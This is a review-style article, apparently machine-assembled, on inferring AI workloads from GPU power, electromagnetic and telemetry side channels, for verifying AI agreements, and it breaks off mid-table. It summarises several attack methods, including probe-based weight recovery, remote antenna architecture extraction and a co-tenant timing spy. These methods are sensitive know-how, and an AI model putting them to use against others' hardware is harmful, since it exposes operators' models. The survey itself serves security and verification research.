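# From single devices to shared data centres: how far the accuracy of AI workload fingerprinting carries over

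## Workload fingerprinting and the path from a chip to a data centre

Workload fingerprinting means inferring what a computer is running from the physical or timing effects of the computation. These effects include power draw, electromagnetic emissions, the time that operations take and the hardware's own usage counters. Each is a side channel, meaning that it reveals something about a program to someone without access to it. Security researchers study side channels mainly as leaks, since an attacker who records a graphics processor (GPU) at work may learn what model its owner runs. More recently, people who work on verifying international agreements about AI have become interested in the same measurements. They want to know whether a data centre is training a new model or only serving an existing one, preferably without reading the operator's code.

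Most published accuracies come from small set-ups. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy on a single NVIDIA H200 GPU that ran one program at a time. A large AI data centre runs one job across thousands of such GPUs, divides other GPUs among several users, and often meters power by the rack or the building. Accuracy may drop there because one meter combines the signals of many machines and slow meters lose detail. For some questions it may stay high, because thousands of GPUs working in step produce a far larger swing in power than one GPU.

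### What verifiers want from it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on large AI projects, meaning projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. One of the six relies on analogue sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. The operator declares its workloads, the verifier uses the meters to estimate how much computing took place, and the declared work should account for nearly all of it. In one version of this "compute accounting", the verifier fingerprints workloads by comparing each chip's physical signature with the one the declared workload should produce. Baker and colleagues expect limited precision, because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% and no simple formula converts its power draw into its rate of computation. They therefore recommend the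 method for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered the narrower goal of checking that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. They thought classification from power and similar measures would probably be difficult against a state that disguises its work. They were more hopeful about a variant in which inspectors get temporary access to the code, record the power draw of approved work on the operator's own machines, and later compare new readings with that baseline. The baseline would also help with an honest operator, because a classifier fitted elsewhere has to cope with different software, model architectures and perhaps chips.

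An attacker and a verifier can judge the same accuracy quite differently. The attacker usually wants detail about one model and may need only one good recording. The verifier can accept a coarse answer, but needs it for thousands of chips over months, with few false accusations.

### From sensor to label

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the cables that feed the GPU. The coil responds to changes faster than about 34 times a second, but not to the steady level. A digitiser sampled its output ten million times a second to produce five-second traces. Each trace served as a single window, the unit that receives a label. In longer recordings, the window has to move. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) slid a five-second window along hours of current, one second at a time.

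Fifty million samples are too many to classify directly, so Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each window to 30 features. Most of these describe how the signal's energy spreads over frequencies, and none depends on the absolute size of the signal. They fed the features into two random forests, which are large sets of decision trees that vote on a label. The first separated AI from non-AI work, and the second separated the AI work into training and inference.

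The forests first have to be trained on windows whose labels are known, and the reported accuracy depends on which windows are held out for testing. Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole language models, so the forests were never trained on recordings of the models used to test them. A random split of the traces would have been an easier test, because recordings of the same model would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

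The sensor can also be internal. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used telemetry, the readings that a GPU reports about itself, through NVIDIA's NVML library. They collected nine values once a second, including power, temperature, utilisation, memory use and clock speeds. This replaces one very fast signal with several slow ones, while the rest of the chain stays much the same.

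### Three tasks of different difficulty

The hardest task is architecture recovery, which means inferring a neural network's layers and their sizes. It matters mostly to attackers and their victims. It requires a trace fine enough to show where one layer ends and the next begins. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables can reveal a network's architecture.

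Program identification is a less demanding task, which is to determine which program from a list produced a trace. Some pairs of programs are easy to tell apart. *Minos* (2026) compares two programs on an AMD MI300X GPU. Inference with a Llama 3.1 model causes power spikes throughout the run. LSMS, a physics code, leaves the GPU near its idle level of about 170 watts most of the time, with rare, tall bursts, because only its matrix inversions run on the GPU. Other programs are similar enough that *Minos* groups them together. This similarity is useful for managing power but makes the programs harder to identify.

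The coarsest task is to classify a workload as training, inference or non-AI computation. Rahman and Tajdari do a version of this with one reading per second, which is too slow to show individual layers.

Accuracies on different tasks cannot be compared. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three equally common classes and 2% of the time with fifty. Rahman and Tajdari make a similar point about WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues that identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. WAVE distinguishes between families of inference workloads, whereas their own classifier distinguishes training from everything else, so WAVE's higher accuracy does not make it the better classifier.

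### Accuracy, precision, recall and false alarms

For the yes-or-no question of whether a GPU is training, Rahman and Tajdari report several measures side by side. Scaled to 1,000 windows, their rates correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Labelled "training" | Labelled "not training" |
|---|---|---|
| Training windows | 530 | 6 |
| Other windows | 14 | 450 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct (980 of 1,000, or 98%). Recall is the share of training windows that the classifier labels as training (530 of 536, or 98.9%). Precision is the share of "training" labels that are correct (530 of 544, or 97.4%). The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of other windows that the classifier wrongly labels as training (14 of 464, or about 3%).

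Precision depends on how common training is. Training makes up more than half of the windows in the table. If it made up one in a hundred, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce about ten correct flags and thirty wrong ones per 1,000 windows, and precision would fall to about 25%.

Accuracy can mislead when one class dominates. With 90 training windows and 10 inference windows, a classifier that labels every window "training" scores 90%. Macro-averaged F1 reduces this problem. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, and the macro average gives every class equal weight, however few windows it has. This classifier gets an F1 of 0.95 for training and zero for inference, so its macro average is 0.47.

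All of these numbers depend on a threshold, the score above which a window counts as flagged. Lowering it catches more training but also raises more false alarms. When a GPU is monitored continuously, alarms per hour matter more than errors per window. Kimpson therefore started an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were flagged, and counted one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

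### What training and inference do to power

Training repeats a cycle called the training step. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of data, in the backward pass the software works out how each weight contributed to the error, and in the optimiser update it changes the weights. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The forward pass draws high power for a short time. The backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more, because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications there and only one in the forward pass. A step may repeat both passes several times before the update. When the software pauses to save a checkpoint, power drops to a plateau near the GPU's baseline.

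During training, the weight update produces a weaker signal than the forward and backward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute this to memory bandwidth, which limits the arithmetic units. They also found that the update contributed most to making training recognisable. Inference has no backward pass or weight update.

Training across many machines adds another low-power phase, in which the GPUs exchange results. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured fine-tuning on 2 to 16 servers and found that the alternation between computing and communicating was more pronounced with more servers.

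Language-model inference has two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, it generates one token at a time for each request and spends most of its time fetching weights and stored context from memory. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that prefill drew 75 to 100% of a chip's rated power on every accelerator it measured. Decode drew about 50 to 60% on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, around 80% on AMD's MI300, and as much as prefill on the Cerebras CS-3. On two small devices, a laptop GPU and a Jetson Orin NX board, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found essentially the same average power in both phases, because memory traffic uses so much of a small chip's power budget. The drop in power from prefill to decode therefore depends partly on the hardware, and a classifier that relies on it may fail on another chip.

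Serving requests can also produce a regular power pattern, as training does. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests started together, finished at similar times and were replaced together, so power rose and fell with a steady period. Real users send requests at irregular times, which should make this pattern less regular.

### Where one can measure

The innermost sensor sits on the GPU board and is read through NVML. It measures a single device, but it is slow. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports that the default reading on an H100 is an average over the past second and the "instant" reading an average over 25 milliseconds, with errors of roughly 5%. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers have had to lengthen their GPU programs artificially, by several orders of magnitude, to collect enough readings. A cloud provider can collect the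 readings from a customer's job, but because they pass through software, an outside verifier has to trust the operator's system or protect the readings in hardware.

A probe on the supply cables, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's coil, still covers a single GPU and is fast enough to follow events within a training step. A verifier can own the probe, but somebody has to open the server to install it and then protect it from tampering.

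One level up, the server's management controller or a power distribution unit in the rack can measure the whole machine, as *TokenPowerBench* (2025) does. The trace then includes the power used by processors, memory and fans as well as the GPUs. Vercellino and colleagues used servers whose four H100s and two CPUs are rated at 3,520 watts together. When one GPU goes from idle to full load, the total changes by about 630 watts, less than a fifth of that maximum. In a rack of ten such servers, the same change is under 2% of the combined maximum.

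Rack meters differ widely in how often they report. On the cluster in *Green500* (2026), the distribution units sample 4,000 times a second internally but report once a second. In the trial that *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes, rack readings came every 20 seconds or every minute, while GPU telemetry came every second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) found that the racks' power supplies consistently gave higher readings than an oscilloscope. The facility's staff control all this equipment, and even for *The xPU-athalon*, administrators had to fetch the distribution-unit data for two of the accelerators.

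A meter at the building's grid connection measures the power used by every room, along with chillers, pumps and conversion losses. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but that the verifier must then estimate and subtract the power used by everything other than the AI chips. They add that precise readings for single chips could instead require thousands of sensors and changes to the server's design.

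Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that verifiers will mostly get meters at the rack or facility input that sample about ten times a second. That is a million times slower than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. A meter that averages over a full second can erase the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The verifier would own the meter, and the operator would control everything behind it. Kimpson and colleagues tested such a meter with simulated power because they had no measurements from a real facility.

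### What laboratory set-ups hold fixed

Laboratory experiments usually record one device running one job at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, and so did Kimpson. Gargiulo and Kulp ran each workload in a continuous loop and made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update. In some of Kimpson's recordings, however, training and inference share the GPU.

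The experimenters chose the workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp used seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs, including the idle GPU. Holding out some of the models tests whether the classifier works on a new model, but a new kind of work is a harder case. A random forest of this type has no label for "something else", so it must assign an unfamiliar program to one of its known classes.

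A fast sensor close to the chip is also common, though not universal, as Rahman and Tajdari's one-second telemetry shows.

Most experiments fit and test the classifier on the same machine. Kimpson tested on a separate day from the fitting, but with the same GPU and probe. Rahman and Tajdari measured how accuracy changes when the hardware does. When the fitting data included runs from the GPU type under test, their classifier correctly labelled every new run of ordinary work on all nine types. When they fitted it on one type of data-centre GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. Classifiers fitted on a laptop or desktop card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

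## What was measured on embedded boards, FPGAs and single GPUs

### Embedded boards

Many of the experiments before 2025 used small AI boards, partly because an attacker can buy one, open it and hold a probe against the chip. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a single-board computer with a small GPU. They placed an electromagnetic probe above the chip and took a billion samples per second while the board ran one of fifteen well-known convolutional networks, a type of neural network common in image recognition. A classifier identified the right network for 99% of 900 test traces.

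The conditions were close to ideal. The researchers slowed the GPU's clock to 76 MHz, about a twelfth of its maximum, which gave them about thirteen samples per clock cycle. A signal from the board started each recording just before the network ran. They fitted and tested the classifier on the same board, and the networks always processed one small image at a time. The test networks differed from the earlier ones only in their random weights, which hardly change the emission, so the test showed mainly that two recordings of the same architecture look alike. The researchers call the near-perfect score unsurprising. They could already tell the fifteen architectures apart by eye, since each family had its own pattern and networks within a family ran for different lengths of time.

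Running time is a good clue only while the input size stays the same. It would probably help much less on a server that groups requests into batches of varying size.

Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues identified a running network's family without a probe in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (2022). They used tegrastats, a utility that comes with Jetson boards and reports memory, processor and GPU use to any user, and got a reading about every 1.6 milliseconds. They collected 3,200 traces, trained a classifier on 80% of them to assign the network to one of eight families, and tested it on the rest. With eight seconds of readings per trace, the classifier was right 99% of the time.

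Accuracy fell to 87.2% when the classifier was tested on versions of the networks it had never seen. For example, it was trained on ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers and tested on ResNets with 34 and 101. On two other Jetson boards, each with its own classifier, accuracy on unseen versions was 79.8% and 95.6%.

Memory use was the most valuable reading. With memory use alone, accuracy on known versions dropped by less than one percentage point, whereas it was 94.2% with GPU use alone. This is partly because a Jetson board's processor and GPU share one main memory, so the board's overall memory figure includes what the GPU has loaded. Data-centre GPUs have their own memory, so this information would have to come from GPU telemetry. The traces also covered complete program runs, in which the board loaded an image and a model, classified the image and stopped. A server that keeps a model in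 memory for days would load it only once. Patwari and colleagues also assumed that nothing else was running, and accuracy fell to 17% when an encryption program worked on 100 megabytes of data in the background.

### Recovering the weights

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, wanted the weights of a network whose architecture they already knew. Their attack uses the fact that a GPU calculates a convolution as a running sum. It multiplies one weight by one input value, adds the product to the sum, and moves on to the next weight:

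new sum = old sum + weight × input

An attacker who knows the input and the old sum can try every plausible value of the weight and calculate the new sum for each. When the chip replaces the old sum with the new one, some of the stored bits flip, and more flips cause slightly stronger emissions. The attacker therefore predicts the number of flips for each guess over many runs with different inputs, and keeps the guess whose predictions correlate best with the measured emissions. The attacker can then calculate the new sum and start on the next weight.

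The effect is so small that some weights on the Jetson Nano took up to 20 million traces to recover. Recording lasted ten days, and the calculation then took about six minutes per weight. The researchers needed at least five billion samples per second to see any effect and used ten billion. They recovered 9,564 of the network's roughly five million parameters, all from the first two layers. At six minutes each, recovering the whole network would take roughly sixty years of computing, although many machines could share the work.

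Horvath and colleagues expect that the attack would also work on larger GPUs but would take more resources. A GPU divides its cores into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has only one, but a large GPU has many and might need a separate probe for each. By 2026, researchers had recovered weights from Tensor Cores, the specialised matrix units that most AI programs now use, again with a probe close to the chip. A verifier doesn't need the weights, so these resource requirements matter mainly to attackers.

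### Why FPGAs give cleaner traces

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. Engineers often use one to build a neural-network accelerator with a fixed dataflow, meaning that data pass through the same multipliers and memories in the same order every time. Horvath and colleagues describe execution on FPGAs as deterministic and sequential. A GPU runs many threads at once, and its scheduler can vary when each one runs.

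At any given moment, an FPGA trace contains less unrelated activity than a GPU trace. Each operation also occurs at the same point in every FPGA recording, so a researcher can average many recordings to reduce random noise without weakening the signal. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so averaging a hundred reduces it tenfold. On a GPU, the timing of an operation varies between recordings, and plain averaging blurs the signal. Aligning their Jetson Nano traces took Horvath and colleagues one to two days of computing.

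Low clock speeds also make these attacks easier. Horvath and colleagues list earlier attacks that recovered weights from FPGAs. The chip ran at 24 or 25 MHz in the three that measured power, and at 320 MHz in an electromagnetic attack from 2024. Their own Jetson boards ran at 625 and 920 MHz.

*Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, a thesis from Georgia Tech, describes an attack on the architecture instead. The target is the Deep Processing Unit, an accelerator that Xilinx developed for its FPGAs. The attacker builds a profile from the emissions of a clone device, then uses it to identify the layers of the network on the victim's device one by one. Because the profile describes layers, it can cover many networks, whereas Horváth and colleagues' classifier can identify only the fifteen on its list. The attack still requires a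 clone with the same accelerator.

### Desktop GPUs

The boundaries between a network's operations can be detectable even on a large GPU. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a three-dollar magnetic sensor within millimetres of the power cable of an NVIDIA Titan V and sampled it 47,000 times a second. The GPU can run the threads of one operation in any order, but it has to finish them all before the next operation starts. It briefly idles between operations, and the magnetic signal drops sharply.

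Maia and colleagues' classifier gave every sample in the trace one of twelve labels, such as convolution or pooling, and was correct for 96.8% of samples. Convolutions take longest and supplied 75% of the test samples, so labelling every sample "convolution" would have scored 75%. The classifier recognised short operations much less reliably, with F1 scores of 0.59 for the sigmoid function and 0.50 for average pooling, compared with 0.99 for convolution. The unweighted mean F1 across all twelve types was 0.79.

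Architecture recovery requires the whole sequence of operations. The researchers tested 64 networks not used in the fitting and recovered the sequence exactly for 40 of them. Across all 64, the recovered sequences needed an average of about 12 corrections per 100 operations. Further models estimated the sizes within convolutional layers with 96 to 97% accuracy. The researchers then adjusted these estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

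The attack relies on several conditions. Maia and colleagues knew the input dimensions and used batches large enough to keep the GPU busy during each operation, typically 64 to 96 images. They kept the software versions constant, excluded networks with complicated branches and recorded only inference. In a workstation with several GPUs, they could still isolate one card's signal as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart.

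Arefin and Serwadda (2021), in *Deep Neural Exposure*, ran ten convolutional networks on an NVIDIA RTX 2060 in a Windows desktop and logged the card's power sensors only 100 times a second with GPU-Z, a free monitoring program. Maia and colleagues had warned that sampling even somewhat below 47,000 times a second would miss short operations. At 100 samples a second, a classifier has to rely on overall properties of the trace, such as how much the power varies.

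Trained on 70% of the data and tested on the other 30%, the best classifier correctly identified 82.8% of the traces when the networks processed pictures of mixed subjects. Its accuracy was 73.6% when they processed only pictures of cats and dogs. No other graphics-intensive program ran during the recordings.

Accuracy fell much more on unfamiliar versions. Arefin and Serwadda fitted a classifier on one network from each of seven families and tested whether it could assign 32 variants to the right family. Its accuracy was 42%, compared with 14% for random guessing. Patwari and colleagues' classifier lost far less accuracy on unseen versions, but they had usually fitted it on two or three members of a family and used memory readings. When Arefin and Serwadda included all 32 variants in the fitting data and had the classifier identify the exact variant, accuracy was 64%.

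### Recording from several metres away

Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), removed the need to touch the computer. Parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock, constantly give off radio waves. Their strength changes when the GPU reads or writes its memory, much as speech changes the strength of an AM radio signal. Each kind of layer uses memory differently, so these changes carry information about the model's architecture.

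The researchers placed an antenna one metre from a PC and tested five consumer graphics cards from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series. They sampled the signal eight million times a second, filtered out noise and kept 10,000 samples per second. The 260 test networks were new to the classifier and included transformers, the type of network behind language models. The classifier identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of time steps and estimated 94.0% of the layer settings correctly.

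Xiao and colleagues spent much of their effort getting enough labelled examples. Marking where each layer begins in a radio trace is laborious because the outside antenna and the GPU do not share a clock. NVIDIA's profiling software can record memory traffic and layer boundaries together, so they first trained their classifier on memory recordings of 2,300 networks, then refined it with radio recordings of 260 others. Without the first stage, layer accuracy was 92.5%.

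Distance reduced accuracy more than a concrete wall did. On one of the cards, layer accuracy fell from 86.7% at five metres to 42.3% at seven. The wall reduced accuracy for layer settings only from 88.4% to 85.7%.

Xiao and colleagues also applied Maia and colleagues' method to their own recordings. That method labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly, but the sequences it recovered needed about 49 corrections per 100 operations, compared with 14 for Xiao and colleagues' method. Accuracy per time step can therefore be high even when half of the recovered architecture is wrong, because long layers contribute many time steps and short layers contribute few.

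In a data centre, the antenna would pick up many GPUs emitting in the same band. Even a Wi-Fi router one metre from the PC cut layer accuracy by 8.7 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of GPUs that share one model, but they have not tried it.

### Training and inference on an H200

Gargiulo and Kulp moved to a data-centre GPU and asked a coarser question. Their seventeen language models have 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model appears once as inference and in three forms of training:

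- Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.
- Gradient accumulation puts several small batches through the forward and backward passes before a single optimiser update.

They recorded each combination ten times and reloaded the model before every run. This produced 510 training traces and 170 inference traces. They also recorded each of the 25 non-AI workloads ten times, which added 250 traces for a total of 930.

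To test the classifier on unseen models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, fitted the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until each group had been tested. They repeated this with four different divisions and averaged the results. Accuracy was 97%, or about 30 wrong labels among 930 traces, and macro-averaged F1 was 0.955. A classifier that always answered "training" would have had an accuracy of 55%.

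In the inference runs, the models only read 512-token prompts (prefill), in batches as large as those used for training, and never generated text (decode). This makes the comparison strict, because a model's training and inference traces then differ only in the backward pass and the optimiser update. But the 97% result doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise decode, on which a real chatbot server also spends much of its time.

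The non-AI class is narrow too. Apart from the idle GPU, it consists of single operations repeated continuously, such as sorting, copying memory, Fourier transforms and matrix multiplication. Some of these are reasonable tests because they also occur inside neural networks. None is a complete application like a physics simulation, which would switch between many operations and might have its own repeating pattern.

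#### The optimiser update

In the trace, the optimiser update looks like a short quiet stretch between two busy ones. The GPU fetches several numbers from memory for every weight but does little arithmetic with them, so the rapid fluctuations in the supply current weaken.

Gargiulo and Kulp measure the depth of this dip. They calculate the strength of the fluctuations every half millisecond and compare the quietest 20 milliseconds with the typical level:

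dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median strength)

The forward and backward passes are fairly even, so a trace without an update has a depth near zero. If the fluctuations fall to 40% of their usual strength during an update, the depth is 0.6.

An idle GPU also goes quiet, so the depth of the quiet period is not enough to identify an update. During an update, more than half of the signal's power lies below 10 kHz. When the GPU is idle, most of what remains is high-frequency noise, with a steady tone at 500 kHz. Gargiulo and Kulp combined the depth and frequency checks into an extra rule for cases where an operator tries to disguise training. They set the depth threshold so that the rule flagged none of their ordinary inference or non-AI traces. The 97% comes from the random forests alone, which detect the update less directly, through features such as the share of quiet time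 and the distribution of power over frequencies.

LoRA changes few weights, so its update is short and less visible in the measurements. On a cluster, the update may be split across GPUs, which also changes its length.

#### Sampling more slowly

A probe that takes ten million samples per second is expensive to run on thousands of GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore repeated the test with fewer samples:

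| Samples per second | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

At the lowest rate, 38,000 samples per second, only one sample in 256 is kept, yet accuracy is just two points below the original. Accuracy is lower at 76,000 samples per second, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The small loss makes sense because almost all of the signal's power lies below 20 kHz. Sampling captures frequencies up to half the sampling rate, which here is 19 kHz.

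A rack or building meter would not necessarily do almost as well. A meter that takes ten samples per second captures only changes slower than five per second. Gargiulo and Kulp's coil misses changes that slow, so the two instruments record different parts of the signal. The coil can reveal a slow rhythm indirectly, because the fast fluctuations grow and shrink with it, but a slow meter does not record those fluctuations. Rahman and Tajdari's one-second telemetry did reveal training, but it combined several kinds of reading over windows of 15 to 60 seconds rather than 5 seconds.

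#### Two choices that help the classifier

Every workload looped continuously on its own GPU, so every five-second window of a recording contained the same mix of activity. A real server waits for requests, and a real training run sometimes pauses to load data or save a checkpoint. The classifier calculates its features over the whole window, so a half-idle window could look quite different from anything in the data it was fitted to.

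Gargiulo and Kulp had to keep training steps short so that every trace contained a complete optimiser update. When they used gradient accumulation, they normally split each update into four small batches. Four would have taken too long for three of the larger models, so they used two or three, and a full cycle then lasted between 1.06 and 1.24 seconds.

If training steps were longer, many windows would miss the update, which is the best clue. For example, if a step lasted 20 seconds and the update took half a second of it, fewer than a quarter of five-second windows would contain a whole update. In most of the others, the classifier would have to recognise training from the forward and backward passes alone. A longer window would solve this problem but delay the answer.

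### The set-ups side by side

| Experiment | Device | Sensor and samples per second | What the classifier had to tell | Test material | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano, slowed clock | Electromagnetic probe, 1 billion | Which of 15 networks | Same architectures, new random weights | 99% of traces |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | Electromagnetic probe, 10 billion | The value of each weight | Two layers of one network | 9,564 parameters recovered |
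| Patwari and colleagues | Jetson Nano | Usage counters, about 600 | Which of 8 families | Known versions; unseen versions of 5 families | 99%; 87% of traces |
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V | Magnetic sensor on cable, 47,000 | Which of 12 operations | 64 separate networks | 96.8% of samples; 40 networks exact |
| Arefin and Serwadda | RTX 2060 | Software power readings, 100 | Which of 10 networks; which of 7 families | Known networks; variants | 83%; 42% of traces |
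| Xiao and colleagues | Five RTX cards | Antenna at 1 metre, 8 million | Which type of layer | 260 unseen networks | 97.6% of time steps |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | H200 | Current probe, 10 million | Training, inference or non-AI | Unseen language models | 97% of traces |

The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because always giving the most common answer would score about 7% on Horváth and colleagues' task, 55% on Gargiulo and Kulp's, and 75% on Maia and colleagues'. The teams also calculate accuracy differently, with some counting whole traces and others counting samples within a trace.

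The choice of test material can matter more than either. Arefin and Serwadda's two scores come from the same card and sensors, yet the lower is about half the higher. Horváth and colleagues tested only architectures on their list of fifteen, and their classifier could not have named any others correctly. A fair ranking would require different methods to label the same recordings, as in Xiao and colleagues' comparison with the older magnetic method.

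## Several jobs sharing one GPU or FPGA

Most of the experiments so far ran a single job on each device. In a data centre, several users or programs may share one GPU, because a small job leaves much of an expensive chip unused. Engineers call this co-location, and they call each user or job a tenant.

A tenant who wants to find out what a neighbour is running relies on sharing, because the neighbour's work competes for the same hardware and changes how fast the tenant's own program runs. But sharing makes the task harder for a verifier with a probe on the GPU's power cable, because the probe records the combined current of all the tenants.

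### Taking turns

By default, programs share an NVIDIA GPU by time-slicing, in which each program gets the whole chip for a short turn while the others wait. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that calculations from different programs never overlap, though data copies may. The chip does no computing while it switches between programs. NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how long a turn lasts, but *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured maximum of about two milliseconds on three consumer cards. At that rate, a busy five-second window contains at least 2,500 turns.

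Suppose that a training job shares a GPU with a chatbot server. On its own, the training job repeats a one-second step. It draws 600 watts for 0.9 seconds during the forward and backward passes, then 300 watts for 0.1 seconds during the optimiser update. The server draws a steady 350 watts while it generates tokens. (These are round numbers for illustration.) If the two programs take equal turns, each runs at half speed, and the average power lies halfway between theirs:

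| Part of the window | Phase of the training job | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.8 seconds | Forward and backward passes | 475 watts |
| 1.8 to 2.0 seconds | Optimiser update | 325 watts |
| 2.0 to 3.8 seconds | Forward and backward passes | 475 watts |
| 3.8 to 4.0 seconds | Optimiser update | 325 watts |
| 4.0 to 5.0 seconds | Forward and backward passes | 475 watts |

With the server, the window contains two updates instead of five, and power drops by 150 watts at each update instead of 300. The training rhythm is still there, but it is slower and weaker.

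A fast probe would also pick up the turns. Each pair of turns lasts four milliseconds, so the current would rise and fall 250 times a second, a frequency that neither job produces alone. A slow meter would record only the averages in the table. Real turns are less regular than in this example, because a program with little work to do uses only part of its turn.

### Running side by side

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run at the same time instead. One server process passes their work to the GPU, and each program gets a share of the streaming multiprocessors. An administrator can limit each program's share of the computing threads and memory, according to *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*, a guide for Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager. The programs still compete for memory bandwidth and for the large cache next to the memory, so they can slow each other down.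 A fatal error in one program also stops the rest. Schieffer and colleagues therefore consider MPS unsuitable for separate users, and NVIDIA describes it as a service for cooperative programs.

Under MPS, the jobs draw power at the same time instead of taking turns. Their combined power is not a simple sum, so subtracting the known power of one job does not leave the power of the other. Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, ran one program on a GPU's 32-bit arithmetic units and another on its 64-bit units. Together, the two programs drew much less power than predicted from separate measurements. The gap was smaller when both programs used the same kind of unit.

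The strictest option is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides the hardware. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* describes the partitions as isolated instances with their own compute and memory. Each looks like a smaller GPU to its user. The 96-gigabyte H100 that Schieffer and colleagues tested can hold seven of the smallest partitions, each with 16 of the 132 multiprocessors and about 11 gigabytes of memory. Jobs in different partitions do not compete for memory bandwidth, so their timing is steadier than under MPS.

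The partitions still share one power supply and one power limit. When Schieffer and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model alone on the whole H100, it drew between 500 and 650 watts. Seven copies, one in each partition, together exceeded the 700-watt limit, and the GPU periodically lowered its clock speed to reduce the power. A quantum-computing simulation running alone hit the limit, and the clock fell from 1,980 to 1,815 MHz. Seven partitioned copies of it drew at most 670 watts, and the clock did not slow, because each copy could use only its own share of the memory bandwidth. A classifier trained on either program running alone would therefore receive a different trace from a partitioned GPU, even if every partition ran the same program.

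An extra job may also be hard to detect from average total power alone. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) reports that on a GPU with a 250-watt limit, further jobs added almost nothing to total power once four of the seven compute slices were occupied.

Telemetry separates the tenants better than a power probe does, but only partly. Under MIG, the GPU reports utilisation for each partition but power only for the whole device. Vamja and colleagues tried to estimate each partition's power from its utilisation. In one test, two language models ran in partitions with two and three slices, and the sum of the estimates differed from the measured total by about 40% on average. Scaling the estimates to match the measured total removes that error, but the split between partitions can't be checked because there are no true figures for each one. A telemetry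 classifier would probably do better to use each partition's utilisation directly and leave power out.

### What a neighbouring tenant can learn

Kim and colleagues used time-slicing to measure a neighbour's GPU activity. Their program repeatedly gives the GPU a task that takes 2.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than one turn, so the task has to stop, wait for the neighbour's turn to end, and finish in its next turn. If the neighbour uses 0.5 milliseconds, the task takes about 3.2 milliseconds, including 0.2 milliseconds of measurement overhead. Thousands of repetitions produce a record of how long the neighbour's turns last. The task is an empty loop that barely uses memory and needs no administrator rights.

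The neighbour was training one of twenty image-recognition networks, and the classifier had to identify which one after one pass through 4,000 images. The F1 score averaged 94.40% across an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090. Changing the training images made little difference on the RTX 4090, where F1 was 95.75% with images from the fitting data and 94.43% with new ones. All twenty networks were in the fitting data, so the test does not cover unfamiliar networks.

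To test the effect of other tenants, the researchers added one, two or three copies of a program called gaussian, from the Rodinia collection of benchmarks. They did this only on the RTX 4090 and with the familiar images, so the fair comparison is with the 95.75% above. The average F1 fell to 73.74%. Most of the loss came from a mismatch between the conditions for fitting and testing:

| Copies during fitting | F1 with 1 copy in the test | F1 with 2 copies | F1 with 3 copies |
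|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
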